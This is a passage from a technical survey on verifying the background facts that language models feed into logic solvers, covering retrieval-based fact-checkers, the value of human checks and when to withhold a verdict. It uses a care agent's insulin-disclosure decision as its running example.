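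Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described the system in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and An, Bayless and colleagues give further details and results in a later version of the paper. It works as follows:

1. A model translates the policy into rules for an SMT solver. People who know the policy can correct them.
2. Several models each translate the customer's question and the chatbot's answer into premises and a claim. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" has a premise about money and a claim about entry.
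3. The solver compares the translations. Its confidence in "if these premises hold, so does this claim" is the share of translations that imply it without ruling out the premises.
4. If the confidence is high enough, the solver tests the claim against the policy. If not, the system reports that the text is ambiguous and shows how the translations differ.

The solver compares what the translations imply, so differences in form do not count as disagreement. An and colleagues contrast this with LINC, an earlier system that samples several translations and takes a vote on the solver's results. LINC can accept translations that reach the same result for different reasons, like samples A and B in the insulin example.

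They tested the service on 563 questions and answers about public policies, running each three times. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Translations that had to agree | Soundness | Valid answers approved | Invalid answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one used | 98.4% | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Two of three | 99.2% | 191 | 14 | 6.8% |
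| All three | 99.4% | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |

*Soundness* here means the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. A system that approved nothing would score 100%, so readers need to consider soundness alongside the number of valid answers approved. Requiring all three translations to agree cut wrong approvals by 63% but cut correct approvals by 47%. The system then approved only 15% of the valid answers, and its overall accuracy was 42.4%. An and colleagues argue that this is acceptable in regulated industries, where a wrong approval does more harm than a delay and the chatbot can revise its answer. Each check took 5 to 15 seconds on average.

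Some of the remaining errors may come from the rules, which a model wrote from each policy and nobody corrected in this test. Three faithful translations of an answer could therefore still lead to a wrong result. On an airline's refund policy, correcting the rules raised the number of valid answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The corrections took a person several hours, but the corrected rules can be reused for every later case.

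### Testing a general rule against examples

A system can also ask one model for the same knowledge in two forms. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling have a model translate each rule of a puzzle into logic, then write one example that the rule should allow and one that it should forbid. A solver tests whether the translated rule allows the first example and forbids the second.

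In one puzzle, Stacy never repairs any type of machine that Yolanda repairs, but a faulty translation required this for only one type of machine. The model's example of a situation the rule should forbid had both of them repairing televisions. The faulty translation allowed it, which exposed the error. On questions from a US law school admission test, GPT-4's translations passed every check 21.7% of the time. The answers to those questions matched the answer key in 94% of cases, and all were correct once the researchers had fixed mistakes in the dataset.

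This method could catch generalisations that ignore exceptions, such as the faulty rule about phoning an ambulance. If asked for a case without a safer option, the model might describe one where the ambulance is an hour away and a neighbour is a nurse. The solver would derive `safer_option(tell)` for that case and find the conflict. But the model would have to generate the slow-ambulance case itself, whereas the puzzles state all their rules in the text.

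### Facts that no model mentions

No published study appears to have measured how often models leave out the same background fact. The results on shared errors are worrying, since whatever leads several models to the same wrong answer could also lead them to overlook the same exception. If two lists both omit the ambulance, comparing them will not reveal the omission.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a related problem, in which a pupil claims that a fake doctor's note allows them to submit homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the system might approve the claim. It would probably list "fake doctor's note" as text it could not translate, which AWS advises users to treat as a warning. A missing background fact produces no such warning, because it does not appear in the text.

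The system does better when the policy has a variable that every translation leaves unset. If the insulin policy had a variable for safer options, the SMT solver would report that "permitted" might be true or false and show a scenario for each. An ASP program with the same facts would treat the unset variable as false and return "permitted".

How a system combines its samples also matters for omissions. If a model mentions the ambulance in 20% of samples, the chance that at least one of ten independent samples mentions it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The chance that a majority mention it is below 1%. Majority voting on facts would therefore discard the exception almost every time, because it counts samples that never considered the ambulance as votes against it. Collecting every fact from every sample works better for finding omissions. The system should treat the rarer facts as doubtful,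 since some will be false, and test whether they could change the verdict.

Even this depends on the model producing the fact in some samples. Suppose it mentions the ambulance in 40% of samples for half of the cases and never for the other half. The average is still 20%, but ten samples will reveal the ambulance in only about 50% of cases. More samples from the same model would hardly improve on that.

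Asking each model directly about every fact that could matter, including `safer_option(tell)`, helps more. A model that would never have mentioned the ambulance then has to answer yes or no, and the answers can differ. This takes one question per fact for every model or sample, so it is most efficient to start with the pivotal facts. Several models may still give the same wrong answer.

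## Checking background facts against retrieved sources

Several models can repeat the same mistake, and asking more models won't reveal it. Checking against a statute or a medical reference book might, because those sources were written independently of the models. But this check works only if someone has written down the relevant fact, and people rarely write down common knowledge.

### From an atom to a decision

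Checking an atom against sources takes five steps:

1. The system turns the atom into a sentence. For example, `health_info(insulin_use)` becomes "A person's use of insulin is health information."
2. It searches the web or a chosen collection of documents.
3. It selects a few passages for a judge, usually a language model, to read.
4. The judge decides whether the passages support the sentence, contradict it or leave it open.
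5. The system updates the program's facts.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a fairly typical design that searches for both matching words and similar meanings, ranks the results, and shows the judge at most eight passages.

The last step depends on whether the model wrote the fact:

| Judge's decision | If the model wrote the fact | If the model left it out |
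|---|---|---|
| Supported | keep it | add it |
| Contradicted | remove it | leave it out |
| Left open | mark it doubtful | mark it doubtful |

Some checkers lack this third outcome for a search that finds nothing. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) instructs its judge to count a claim as refuted if a thorough search finds no evidence for it. A rule-based system that did the same would delete `emergency(tell)` if it found nothing about the resident's condition, which would change the verdict to "forbidden". Marking the fact as doubtful lets the operator run a stability test instead.

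### What an atom loses as a sentence

Translated literally, `safer_option(tell)` means "there is a safer option than telling". Nobody could check that without knowing who would tell whom and what the policy means by "safer". A better version would be "some other action would protect this unconscious diabetic resident just as well as telling the neighbour about the insulin would, and would disclose less".

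Fact-checking systems often have a model add such details. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a model splits a text into single claims, then uses the surrounding text to replace pronouns and incomplete names and to restore missing times, causes, comparisons and presuppositions. An atom has no surrounding text, so the system has to take these details from the case record and the policy's definitions.

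Checking a claim without its context can lead a system to reject it for the wrong reason. In an example from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), John Smith talks about regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the claim doesn't mention the podcast, a search may find statements in which he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and the system may wrongly reject the claim.

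However, a more complete sentence can be harder to search for. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* compared methods on claims about the half-lives of atomic nuclei. Searching for the full sentence returned no paper for 83 of 85 claims, so the researchers searched for the name of the nucleus and "isomer half-life" instead. A system can likewise search with a short query and give the judge the full sentence.

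Translating facts into English can also hide an error. `medical_info(insulin_use)` and `health_info(insulin_use)` become almost the same sentence, so a search could confirm a fact that the policy's rules never use.

### FActScore, SAFE and their successors

*FActScore* (2023), a widely used version of this check, splits a text into short facts, compares each with a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share the source supports. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the score: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Background facts often break the first two. Doctors can disagree about `safer_option(tell)`, and a pivotal fact matters more than one that cannot affect the verdict.

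SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it also splits a text into individual facts, but it checks them with Google searches instead of a fixed source.

Searching separately for every fact takes a lot of resources, so Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained a small model to group related claims, search only when its confidence was low, and reuse earlier results. They compared it with earlier checkers, including VeriFastScore, which searches sentence by sentence and then judges all the claims together. The last two columns show how often each checker accepted claims that the benchmark labelled as unsupported.

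| Checker | Searches per answer | VeriFastScore data | FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 69% | 42% |
| FActScore | 36 | 57% | 47% |
| SAFE | 107 | 64% | 66% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer | 3 | 42% | 36% |

Even the best checkers accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. More searching didn't reliably help. SAFE made the most searches but did worse on FaStFact-Bench than Opus did without search. But the checkers use different models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

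SAFE made a different kind of error on harder claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on sentences from AI-written research reports. The paper's own system, DeepFact-Eval, summarises whole documents and asks follow-up questions about each, while SAFE reads only the snippets in search results. All the checkers in the next table used GPT-4.1. The last two columns are estimates from the reported accuracy, precision and recall.

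| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | negligible | 80% | 59% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 | 22% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 | 76% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of five | 77.9% | $0.30 | 61% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of ten | 76.3% | $0.21 | 56% | 11% |

SAFE caught the most unsupported claims, but it also rejected more than half of the supported ones. Huang and colleagues explain that checkers like it often answer "unsupported" when a search fails. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, was too lenient and accepted passages that were only loosely about the same topic.

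Checking claims in groups cut DeepFact-Eval's cost by about three-quarters or more. The loss of accuracy, which Huang and colleagues call minor, came entirely from accepting more unsupported claims, the error the check is supposed to prevent. The results may also overstate DeepFact-Eval's accuracy somewhat, because experts revised the benchmark's labels after reading its arguments.

At $1.16 per claim, checking 20 background facts would cost about $23 per case. An operator could save most of that by checking only the pivotal facts. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes another way to save money, in which a small model accepts a claim when it is more than 99% confident that a passage supports it and passes the rest to a more expensive model.

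### Errors after the search has succeeded

A system can find the right passage and still get the answer wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a fairly small model on 293 claims, first using collections that contained little except the relevant evidence. One search returned all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, even though the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them.

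In 15 of the 33 cases, the judge abstained. In the other 18, the system's validation rules overrode the judge's definite answer. In one of these, the claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country. The judge correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted this, but it entered "supported". The validation rules found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

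Pavlíček and colleagues then repeated the test with full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the model plan its searches or ask follow-up questions did not recover the loss. In the small collections, these strategies had used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain.

In a rule program, the effect of these errors depends on how the system handles the facts in the final step. Marking them as doubtful may delay some verdicts unnecessarily, while deleting them leaves out facts that the model had right.

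### Why sources leave out the obvious

In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme described *reporting bias*, the tendency of texts to omit common facts and mention unusual ones. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, roughly that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Few people would write that an unconscious person cannot phone for help. A search may therefore find less evidence for an obvious fact than for a surprising one.

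Reporting bias also affects a model's training data, but not always its answers. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large ones can overcome some forms of the bias. A large model may therefore supply an obvious fact that is hard to find by searching. But *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that models trained on image captions did badly at kinds of reasoning that depend on details people usually omit from captions. Asking annotators explicitly for those details looked more promising.

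Fact-checking benchmarks show little about how well systems check obvious facts, because such facts are often taken for granted. The instructions for *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims, let annotators rely on facts such as "Canada is a country" without giving evidence. For the same reason, *Commonsense on Demand* used a judge model without any reference texts.

When people do write down commonsense knowledge, they usually write generics. *Know your exceptions* (2024) points out that generics don't indicate how many cases fit them. For example, a first-aid page might correctly advise readers to phone an ambulance if a diabetic is unconscious, but still seem to support the model's faulty rule about phoning an ambulance.

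### Checking commonsense with and without sources

Even so, retrieval improved commonsense checking in two experiments with older models. In *CREAK*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2021) collected true and false claims such as "Harry Potter can teach classes on how to fly on a broomstick". They classified 100 of these claims and found that looking up facts was enough to check only 18. Another 28 needed common sense alone, and 54 needed both.

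In *Retrieval Augmentation for Commonsense Reasoning*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid reporting bias by collecting over 20 million commonsense statements, such as that a goat has four legs. People had written some of them for the purpose. The table shows accuracy on true-or-false claims, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Claims | Model | Source | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
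|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | RoBERTa Large | Wikipedia | 80.3% | 84.3% |
| CREAK | T5-large | commonsense collection | 77.3% | 84.2% |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | T5-large | commonsense collection | 54.6% | 61.8% |

Individual people averaged 96% on a sample of CREAK, so retrieval closed only part of the gap with human accuracy. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, which covers everyday knowledge more generally, even the improved score was not far above chance.

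Yu and colleagues also had to train a search model specifically for commonsense. On an earlier version of CommonsenseQA, a search model trained on Wikipedia placed the right statement among its top five results 4% of the time, compared with 62% for their model. An operator who connects an ordinary search tool to a collection of commonsense statements may therefore see little benefit.

Newer models depend less on retrieval. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on nine datasets, most of them about facts that an encyclopaedia could settle. It measured how often a checker rated a randomly chosen false claim as more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one. Three small models averaged 72.0% from memory and 77.5% with Google results. GPT-4.1 scored 84.0% from memory alone. The comparison doesn't include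 GPT-4.1 with search results, so it doesn't show how much a strong model would gain from them.

Checking a fact from a model's memory also takes much less computing time than checking it against search results. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. It scored as well as the same model did when given search results, in about a twentieth of the time. But if the model being used for the check also wrote the background fact, the check relies on the same memory that may have produced the error.

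### What retrieval can settle in the insulin case

Sources are most useful for facts that somebody had a reason to record precisely. A medical reference can settle a drug's class, and a statute can settle the legal definition of health information, the income limit for a benefit, or the date a rule took effect. Sources are much less useful for deciding what counts as an emergency, a safer option or a reasonable effort.

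Lawmakers often choose words like "reasonable" so that courts can decide case by case. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that better retrieval cannot settle how such words apply, because no reference material covers every context. That seems right in general, but past rulings can narrow the question. In *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025), a model extracts judges' reasons for deciding whether a place was a "dwelling", then uses them to explain the term. This method depends on courts having ruled on similar cases, and they are unlikely to have ruled on one like a care agent's conversation with a neighbour.

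Asking a model what a word ordinarily means is a poor substitute for checking retrieved sources. US federal judges have asked models about "landscaping" and "physically restrained", but *Prompting from the bench* (2025) cites evidence that the answers change with the wording of the question.

In the original insulin case, a statute could easily confirm `health_info(insulin_use)`, but that fact is not pivotal. First-aid guidance could confirm that an unconscious diabetic is an emergency, though it couldn't show whether this resident is unconscious or asleep. A search about `safer_option(tell)` would probably find advice to phone an ambulance. This suggests a safer option may exist, but no web page can show whether the phone works or how soon an ambulance would reach this resident.

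Under the probabilities used earlier, "permitted" had a 64% chance of being right. Confirming both facts the model wrote, the health fact and the emergency, would raise that only to 70%, because there is still a 30% chance of a safer option. The verdict would then depend entirely on whether a safer option exists, which the model left out.

An operator can get more from retrieval by splitting `safer_option(tell)` into smaller questions. Sources can settle whether ambulance dispatchers must keep medical details confidential. The case record may show how far away the ambulance is, but someone still has to decide whether it would arrive soon enough. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* argues that open-ended legal terms cannot be broken into well-defined factors, so splitting the question will probably never remove the need for judgement.

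### Searching for facts the model left out

A checker that reads only the facts a model wrote will not notice that `safer_option(tell)` is missing. *FActScore* has this limitation, and a model that writes fewer facts can score higher on it. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) argues that leaving out key information can do as much harm as stating something false, and tests ways of detecting what a text is missing.

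*Beyond Precision* (2026) builds a list of reference facts from retrieved sources, gives more weight to the important ones, and measures how many of them an answer includes. Models covered the most important facts better than the full set. But the method can detect a missing fact only if it appears in the sources. Because of reporting bias, a reference list for the insulin case might leave out the same obvious facts that the model does.

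A rule program is a better starting point, because filling in its rules produces a list of the absent atoms that could matter. The system can turn each atom into a sentence and search for it. It can therefore search for `safer_option(tell)` even if no model or web page has linked telling a neighbour to ambulances.

If a checker treats a failed search as a refutation, it will not restore an atom that the model omitted, and the program will go on treating that atom as false. SAFE rejected 59% of the supported claims in Huang and colleagues' test. If it did as badly on omitted atoms, it would fail to restore more than half of the true ones.

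### Conflicting, outdated and planted sources

How a system should handle disagreement between sources depends on why they disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) recommends describing both sides when sources differ in their opinions or research findings, and preferring newer information when one source is outdated. In a rule program, a difference of opinion is a reason to leave the fact undecided.

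Outdated evidence also affects benchmarks. *CAAFC* (2026) identified 57 claims in AVeriTeC for which newer evidence pointed to a different answer than the dataset's evidence did. However, the newest source is not always the right one for a policy. A decision about someone's benefits in 2023 needs the 2023 income limit, even if a newer page gives a different figure. The search therefore needs the date of the case, which the atom may not contain.

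Some sources are unreliable, and someone with an interest in the verdict could publish a false page for the system to find. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs a model to prefer government sites, peer-reviewed journals and major news outlets over blogs and forums. For definitions and thresholds, an operator can search only a fixed collection, such as the statute and an official drug reference. A fixed collection is harder to tamper with, but it will contain even less about everyday facts than the web does. Counting how many pages agree is a weaker safeguard, because they may all have copied the same mistake.

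### When the judge relies on its memory

A judge may ignore the outside evidence that retrieval provides. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removed supporting evidence in stages and found that models often kept the same verdict without it. Retrieval may therefore fail to correct a false belief that the judge shares with the model that wrote the fact.

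Standard benchmarks can hide this problem. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) notes that they pair claims with clean, correct evidence. A judge with a good memory can therefore score well on them while ignoring the evidence.

Asking a model to cite a source doesn't ensure that its answer comes from that source. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), researchers altered values in the retrieved passages so that an answer from memory would contradict them. They used a separate model to score how strongly the cited passage supported each claim. For one of the models tested, none of the 35 passages cited for answers from memory contained the stated value, compared with 96.5% of those cited for answers based on the text. Yet the answers from memory received higher support scores on average, 0.329 against 0.214. Overall, the scores separated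 the two groups barely better than chance. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that seems to agree with what it has already written.

The same model can also misdirect the search. If it misclassifies the unconscious resident as asleep, it may search for advice about sleeping diabetics and find accurate pages that don't apply. A different model could write the query from the case record without access to the first model's facts.

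An operator can test whether the judge is using its sources by removing the passages it appeared to rely on and asking again. If the judge still answers "supported", the first answer may have come from memory, and the operator should give it no more weight than another model's unsourced answer.

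## Deciding what people should check and when to withhold a verdict

A search can confirm what a statute says about health information, but a person has to judge whether an ambulance would reach this resident soon enough. A person's time usually costs far more than a search or a solver run, so a care organisation cannot have staff check every background fact. It has to choose the checks most likely to prevent a wrong verdict and decide what the agent should do when nobody has time to check.

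### The value of a check

A check is worth making if the wrong verdicts it should prevent cost more than the check itself:

```
value of checking f = L × (error now − expected error after checking f)
                      − cost of checking f
```

L is the cost of one wrong verdict, and "error" is the chance that the verdict is wrong. Under the probabilities used earlier, "permitted" has a 0.363 chance of being wrong. Suppose that a care manager can find out for certain whether there is a safer option than telling the neighbour:

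1. There is a 30% chance that a safer option exists. The agent would then switch to "forbidden", which would have a 0.02 chance of being wrong.
2. There is a 70% chance that none exists. The agent would keep "permitted", which would have a 0.098 chance of being wrong.

The expected error after the check is therefore 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.098 ≈ 0.075. The same calculation for each fact gives:

| Fact checked | Expected error afterwards | Fall |
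|---|---|---|
| `safer_option(tell)` | 0.075 | 0.288 |
| `emergency(tell)` | 0.267 | 0.096 |
| `health_info(insulin_use)` | 0.363 | 0 |

Checking only the health fact can't change the verdict, because "permitted" remains more likely whatever the manager finds. If a wrong verdict costs $100 and each check takes $10 of the manager's time, checking the safer option is worth $18.80, while checking the emergency loses 40 cents.

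These values change after every answer, so the agent should recalculate them each time instead of giving the manager a fixed list of checks. If the manager finds a safer option, the emergency no longer matters, and only the health fact could still overturn "forbidden". If there is no safer option, confirming or ruling out the emergency would reduce the remaining error from 0.098 to 0.002.

Decision analysts call the expected gain from a check, before subtracting its cost, the expected value of partial perfect information. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, illustrate it with the choice between three Swiss sites for storing nuclear waste. Uncertainty about one geological factor may greatly affect the estimated risk of erosion without affecting which site is best. They recommend further studying the factors that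 could change the choice, even if those factors affect the risk less. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) makes the same argument for preferring this measure to other kinds of sensitivity analysis.

*A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) adds that receiving and using perfect information never makes a decision worse. This is true on average, if the probabilities are right. In a single case, a check can still do harm by correcting only one of two errors that cancelled each other out.

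### Why the least certain fact may not need checking

A simpler method is to have people check the facts with the lowest model confidence. In the insulin case, this method also puts `safer_option(tell)` first, but only if someone has asked the model about it. If the queue contains only facts the model wrote, the manager will check the emergency and the health fact and never consider the ambulance.

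The two methods can also disagree when every fact is in the queue. Suppose the model assigned only a 60% probability to insulin use being health information, with the other probabilities unchanged. That fact would be the least certain, but checking it still could not change the decision, while checking the safer option would reduce the error from 0.222 to 0.162.

Calculating the value of a check requires a probability for every doubtful fact, and those estimates may be poor. An operator who doesn't trust them can still use the solver to rule out facts that cannot affect the verdict, then check the least certain of the rest first.

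### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far, both kinds of wrong verdict have been equally bad. If wrongly permitting does harm P and wrongly forbidding does harm F, the agent should choose "permitted" when its probability is above P / (P + F). Equal harms give a threshold of 0.5. If wrongly permitting is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.75, and the agent should start with "forbidden", because "permitted" has a probability of only 0.637.

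The table shows how much each check reduces the expected cost, when the less serious mistake costs 1.

| Fact checked | Equal costs | Wrongly permitting costs 3 | Wrongly forbidding costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `safer_option(tell)` | 0.288 | 0.426 | 0.276 |
| `emergency(tell)` | 0.096 | 0 | 0.092 |
| `health_info(insulin_use)` | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |

When wrongly permitting is worse, the health fact becomes the one worth checking, instead of the emergency. Confirming the emergency would raise the probability of "permitted" only to 0.706, still below the threshold, while finding that insulin use is not health information would make "permitted" certain. The people who decide how bad each mistake is therefore also influence which facts get checked, and they should make that decision before anyone starts reviewing cases.

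### Learning which question to ask

Someone also has to put the question to the manager in words. *ClarifyDelphi*, the system that asks about circumstances likely to change a moral judgement, learned to write its questions by reinforcement learning:

1. The system reads a situation, such as offering someone a cup of coffee, and writes a question, such as "Who did you offer it to?"
2. Another model imagines two answers, one that supports the usual judgement (a colleague) and one that weakens it (a toddler).
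3. Delphi, a model that rates actions as bad, OK or good, judges the situation with each answer added.
4. The system earns a larger reward the more Delphi's two sets of probabilities differ.

"When did you offer it?" would earn little, because the time of day rarely affects whether offering coffee is acceptable.

The researchers then asked people whether they could think of one answer that would support their own judgement and another that would reverse it. People could do this for 44% of the system's questions, compared with 34% for the same kind of model without reinforcement learning and 37% for a model that always asked "why". Another version generated many questions and selected the one that made the most difference to Delphi. The answers to its questions reversed Delphi's judgement more often, 33% of the time against 25%, but people could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of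 them. Choosing questions only by their effect on Delphi seems to have led to some that mattered less to people.

A rule program avoids part of this problem, because the solver can calculate exactly how each answer affects the verdict. But the reward also does not account for how likely each answer is. Both `emergency(tell)` and `safer_option(tell)` can reverse the insulin verdict, so a reward based only on the change would score them the same, even though checking the safer option prevents three times as many errors. *ClarifyDelphi* cites a 2018 method by Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III that is closer to what a care agent needs, because it ranks clarification questions by the expected value of perfect information.

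Few studies have tested whether general-purpose models notice when they need more information to make a moral judgement. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had 590 people compare answers from six models and from members of the public on 12 moral scenarios. Four models did better than the public at identifying further information that might be relevant, and the other two did about as well. In a second experiment, which buried the important details among irrelevant ones, several models did worse than people at picking out what mattered morally. A resident's care record is probably more like the scenarios in the second experiment than those in the first. The comparison measured how good the answers seemed, and nobody tested whether the missing information would have changed a verdict.

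*BayesBench* (2026) comes closer to the idea of a pivotal fact. Its instructions define a scale from 1 to 5 for rating each detail of a moral story, where 5 means the detail alone could determine or reverse the verdict. One example is that a man asked his partner to throw away his old guitar. The rating relies on judgement, but with a rule program, one can test this by running the solver with and without the fact.

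None of this helps with circumstances missing from the program. For those, a reviewer could use a short list of the kinds of circumstance that often change people's judgements. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* lists several from moral psychology, including how close the people involved are and how directly someone acts.

### How reliable reviewers are

All the values so far assume that the care manager is always right. If the manager's answer about the safer option is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, the expected error after the check rises from 0.075 to 0.160. Below about 66% accuracy, the check has no value because the manager's answer is too unreliable to justify changing the verdict.

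Reviewers can fall below that level when the material is hard to read. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked 41 software engineers and graduate students to review policies that control who can open files in cloud storage. In the hardest task, participants compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same access. When they read the policies' code, only 39% correctly answered that the second policy had removed no access, and many reported changes that did not exist. With a tool that summarised what each policy allowed, 93% answered correctly.

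The tool derives an exact description of the files a policy permits without using a language model, then has a model simplify that description. If the simplified version differs too much from the exact one, the tool shows the exact one instead.

Everyone used the code first and the tool second, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have raised the number of correct answers on this task from 16 to at most about 28. The actual number was 38, so the tool probably caused much of the improvement, at least for these two scenarios and this group of people. For a care agent, the equivalent would be to replace `safer_option(tell)` with a plain question and the consequence of each answer: "Could the agent protect the resident just as well without telling the neighbour? If so, the policy forbids telling. If not, it allows it."

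A clear summary could still worsen *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. The experiment didn't include summaries with deliberate errors, so it can't show whether participants would have noticed one. If the manager sees "no safer option" on the screen and overlooks half of the safer options that do exist, the check reduces the error by 0.144 instead of 0.288, even if the manager never reports a safer option that doesn't exist. An operator could ask for the manager's answer before showing the model's, and occasionally include cases with known errors to measure how many the manager catches.

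Reviewers also disagree. In Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, an average of 72% of raters chose the more popular of two answers, where an even split would give 50%. In *ClarifyDelphi*, five people each wrote a question about each situation, and two or more wrote exactly the same question in only 10% of situations. Some questions differed only in wording. For "tipping people decently", three of the five people asked about the quality of the service in different words.

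If a fact may be contested, a single reviewer's answer won't show any disagreement. Asking a second person doubles the review work but shows whether the fact is disputed. If the two disagree, the system should leave the fact open and test whether the verdict depends on it.

### Leaving a verdict undecided

A rule program can have a third verdict for cases where an important fact is unknown. In the insulin program, a programmer could add one rule and replace the rule for "permitted":

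```
undecided(A) :- discloses(A,I), health_info(I), emergency(A),
                not safer_option(A), not -safer_option(A).
permitted(A) :- action(A), not forbidden(A), not undecided(A).
```

The first rule applies when an emergency might excuse the disclosure but the program does not establish whether a safer option exists. With the model's original two facts, the program now returns "undecided" instead of "permitted". The program would still wrongly permit the disclosure if the model left out the health fact. A stability test covers every doubtful fact on the operator's list, so it is a safer basis for withholding verdicts than a separate rule for each omission.

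Withholding a verdict makes sense when it has a lower expected loss than releasing either verdict. Suppose either mistake has a loss of 1 and passing the case to a person has a loss of 0.2. The agent should then release "permitted" when its probability is above 0.8, release "forbidden" when that probability is below 0.2, and withhold in between. At 0.637 it would withhold. If a check then ruled out a safer option, the probability would rise to 0.902 and the agent could release "permitted". If withholding has a loss above 0.5, it is never worthwhile, because the likelier verdict is wrong at most half the time.

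*Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) describes a similar approach in medicine, where probability thresholds separate patients doctors should treat at once from those they should test first. Near a threshold, a small change in a test's assumed accuracy could change the decision. An agent should therefore be more cautious about releasing a verdict when the probability is barely above the threshold.

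An "undecided" verdict also doesn't determine what the agent should do while a resident is unconscious, so the policy needs a *default*, an action to take until someone settles the doubt. A cautious default does limited harm if it turns out to be wrong and leaves the other choices open. For example, the agent could call an ambulance, give the medical details to the dispatcher and ask the neighbour to stay nearby. It could still tell the neighbour the details later, but it couldn't undo a disclosure. A default of "forbidden" is not always the cautious one, though. If the phone network is down and the neighbour is the only help available, waiting could do more harm than disclosing the details.

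Some governments decide in advance which cases go to people. The New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) announced a law that allows wider automation of welfare decisions that are "straightforward and do not require discretion". This rule is easy to apply and keeps judgements like `safer_option(tell)` with people. It gives less protection when a simple calculation depends on a false fact, because the calculation still looks straightforward.

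### Calibrated sets of verdicts

*Conformal prediction* offers another way to decide when to withhold. It returns a set of possible answers and uses past cases to choose how large the set must be. For a rule program with two verdicts, the method could work like this:

1. Collect 99 cases with confirmed verdicts. For each, record 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the correct verdict.
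2. Put these scores in order and take the 90th smallest as the limit.
3. In a new case, include every verdict whose score is no higher than the limit.
4. If the set contains one verdict, release it. Otherwise, pass the case to a person.

Suppose the limit is 0.7. In the original insulin case, "permitted" scores 0.363 and "forbidden" scores 0.637, so the set contains both and the system withholds a verdict. If someone rules out a safer option, "forbidden" scores 0.902 and drops out of the set.

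If new cases resemble the 99 past ones, the set will contain the correct verdict at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even if the system's probabilities are poor, although more sets will then contain both verdicts. But the 90% applies to all the sets, including those that contain both verdicts and so cannot be wrong. If 60% of cases produced both verdicts, all the errors would fall among the other 40%, and up to a quarter of the released verdicts could be wrong. An operator should therefore measure the error rate among released verdicts separately.

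*An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (Kaur, McPheat and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method to answer set programs. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, translated puzzles about the positions of objects into these programs. The method kept sampling programs, discarded those that were poor or too similar to earlier ones, and stopped when confidence in the set was high enough. On one-step puzzles, accuracy was 80%, compared with 45% when the model wrote a single program.

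However, the statistical guarantee in this experiment covered only syntax, not correct answers, because Kaur and colleagues counted a program as acceptable if clingo could read it. A program could pass with `top("U","N")` where the text said that U was above N and to the right. To get a guarantee about verdicts, an operator would have to calibrate on cases with confirmed verdicts and accept a program only if it produced the confirmed verdict.

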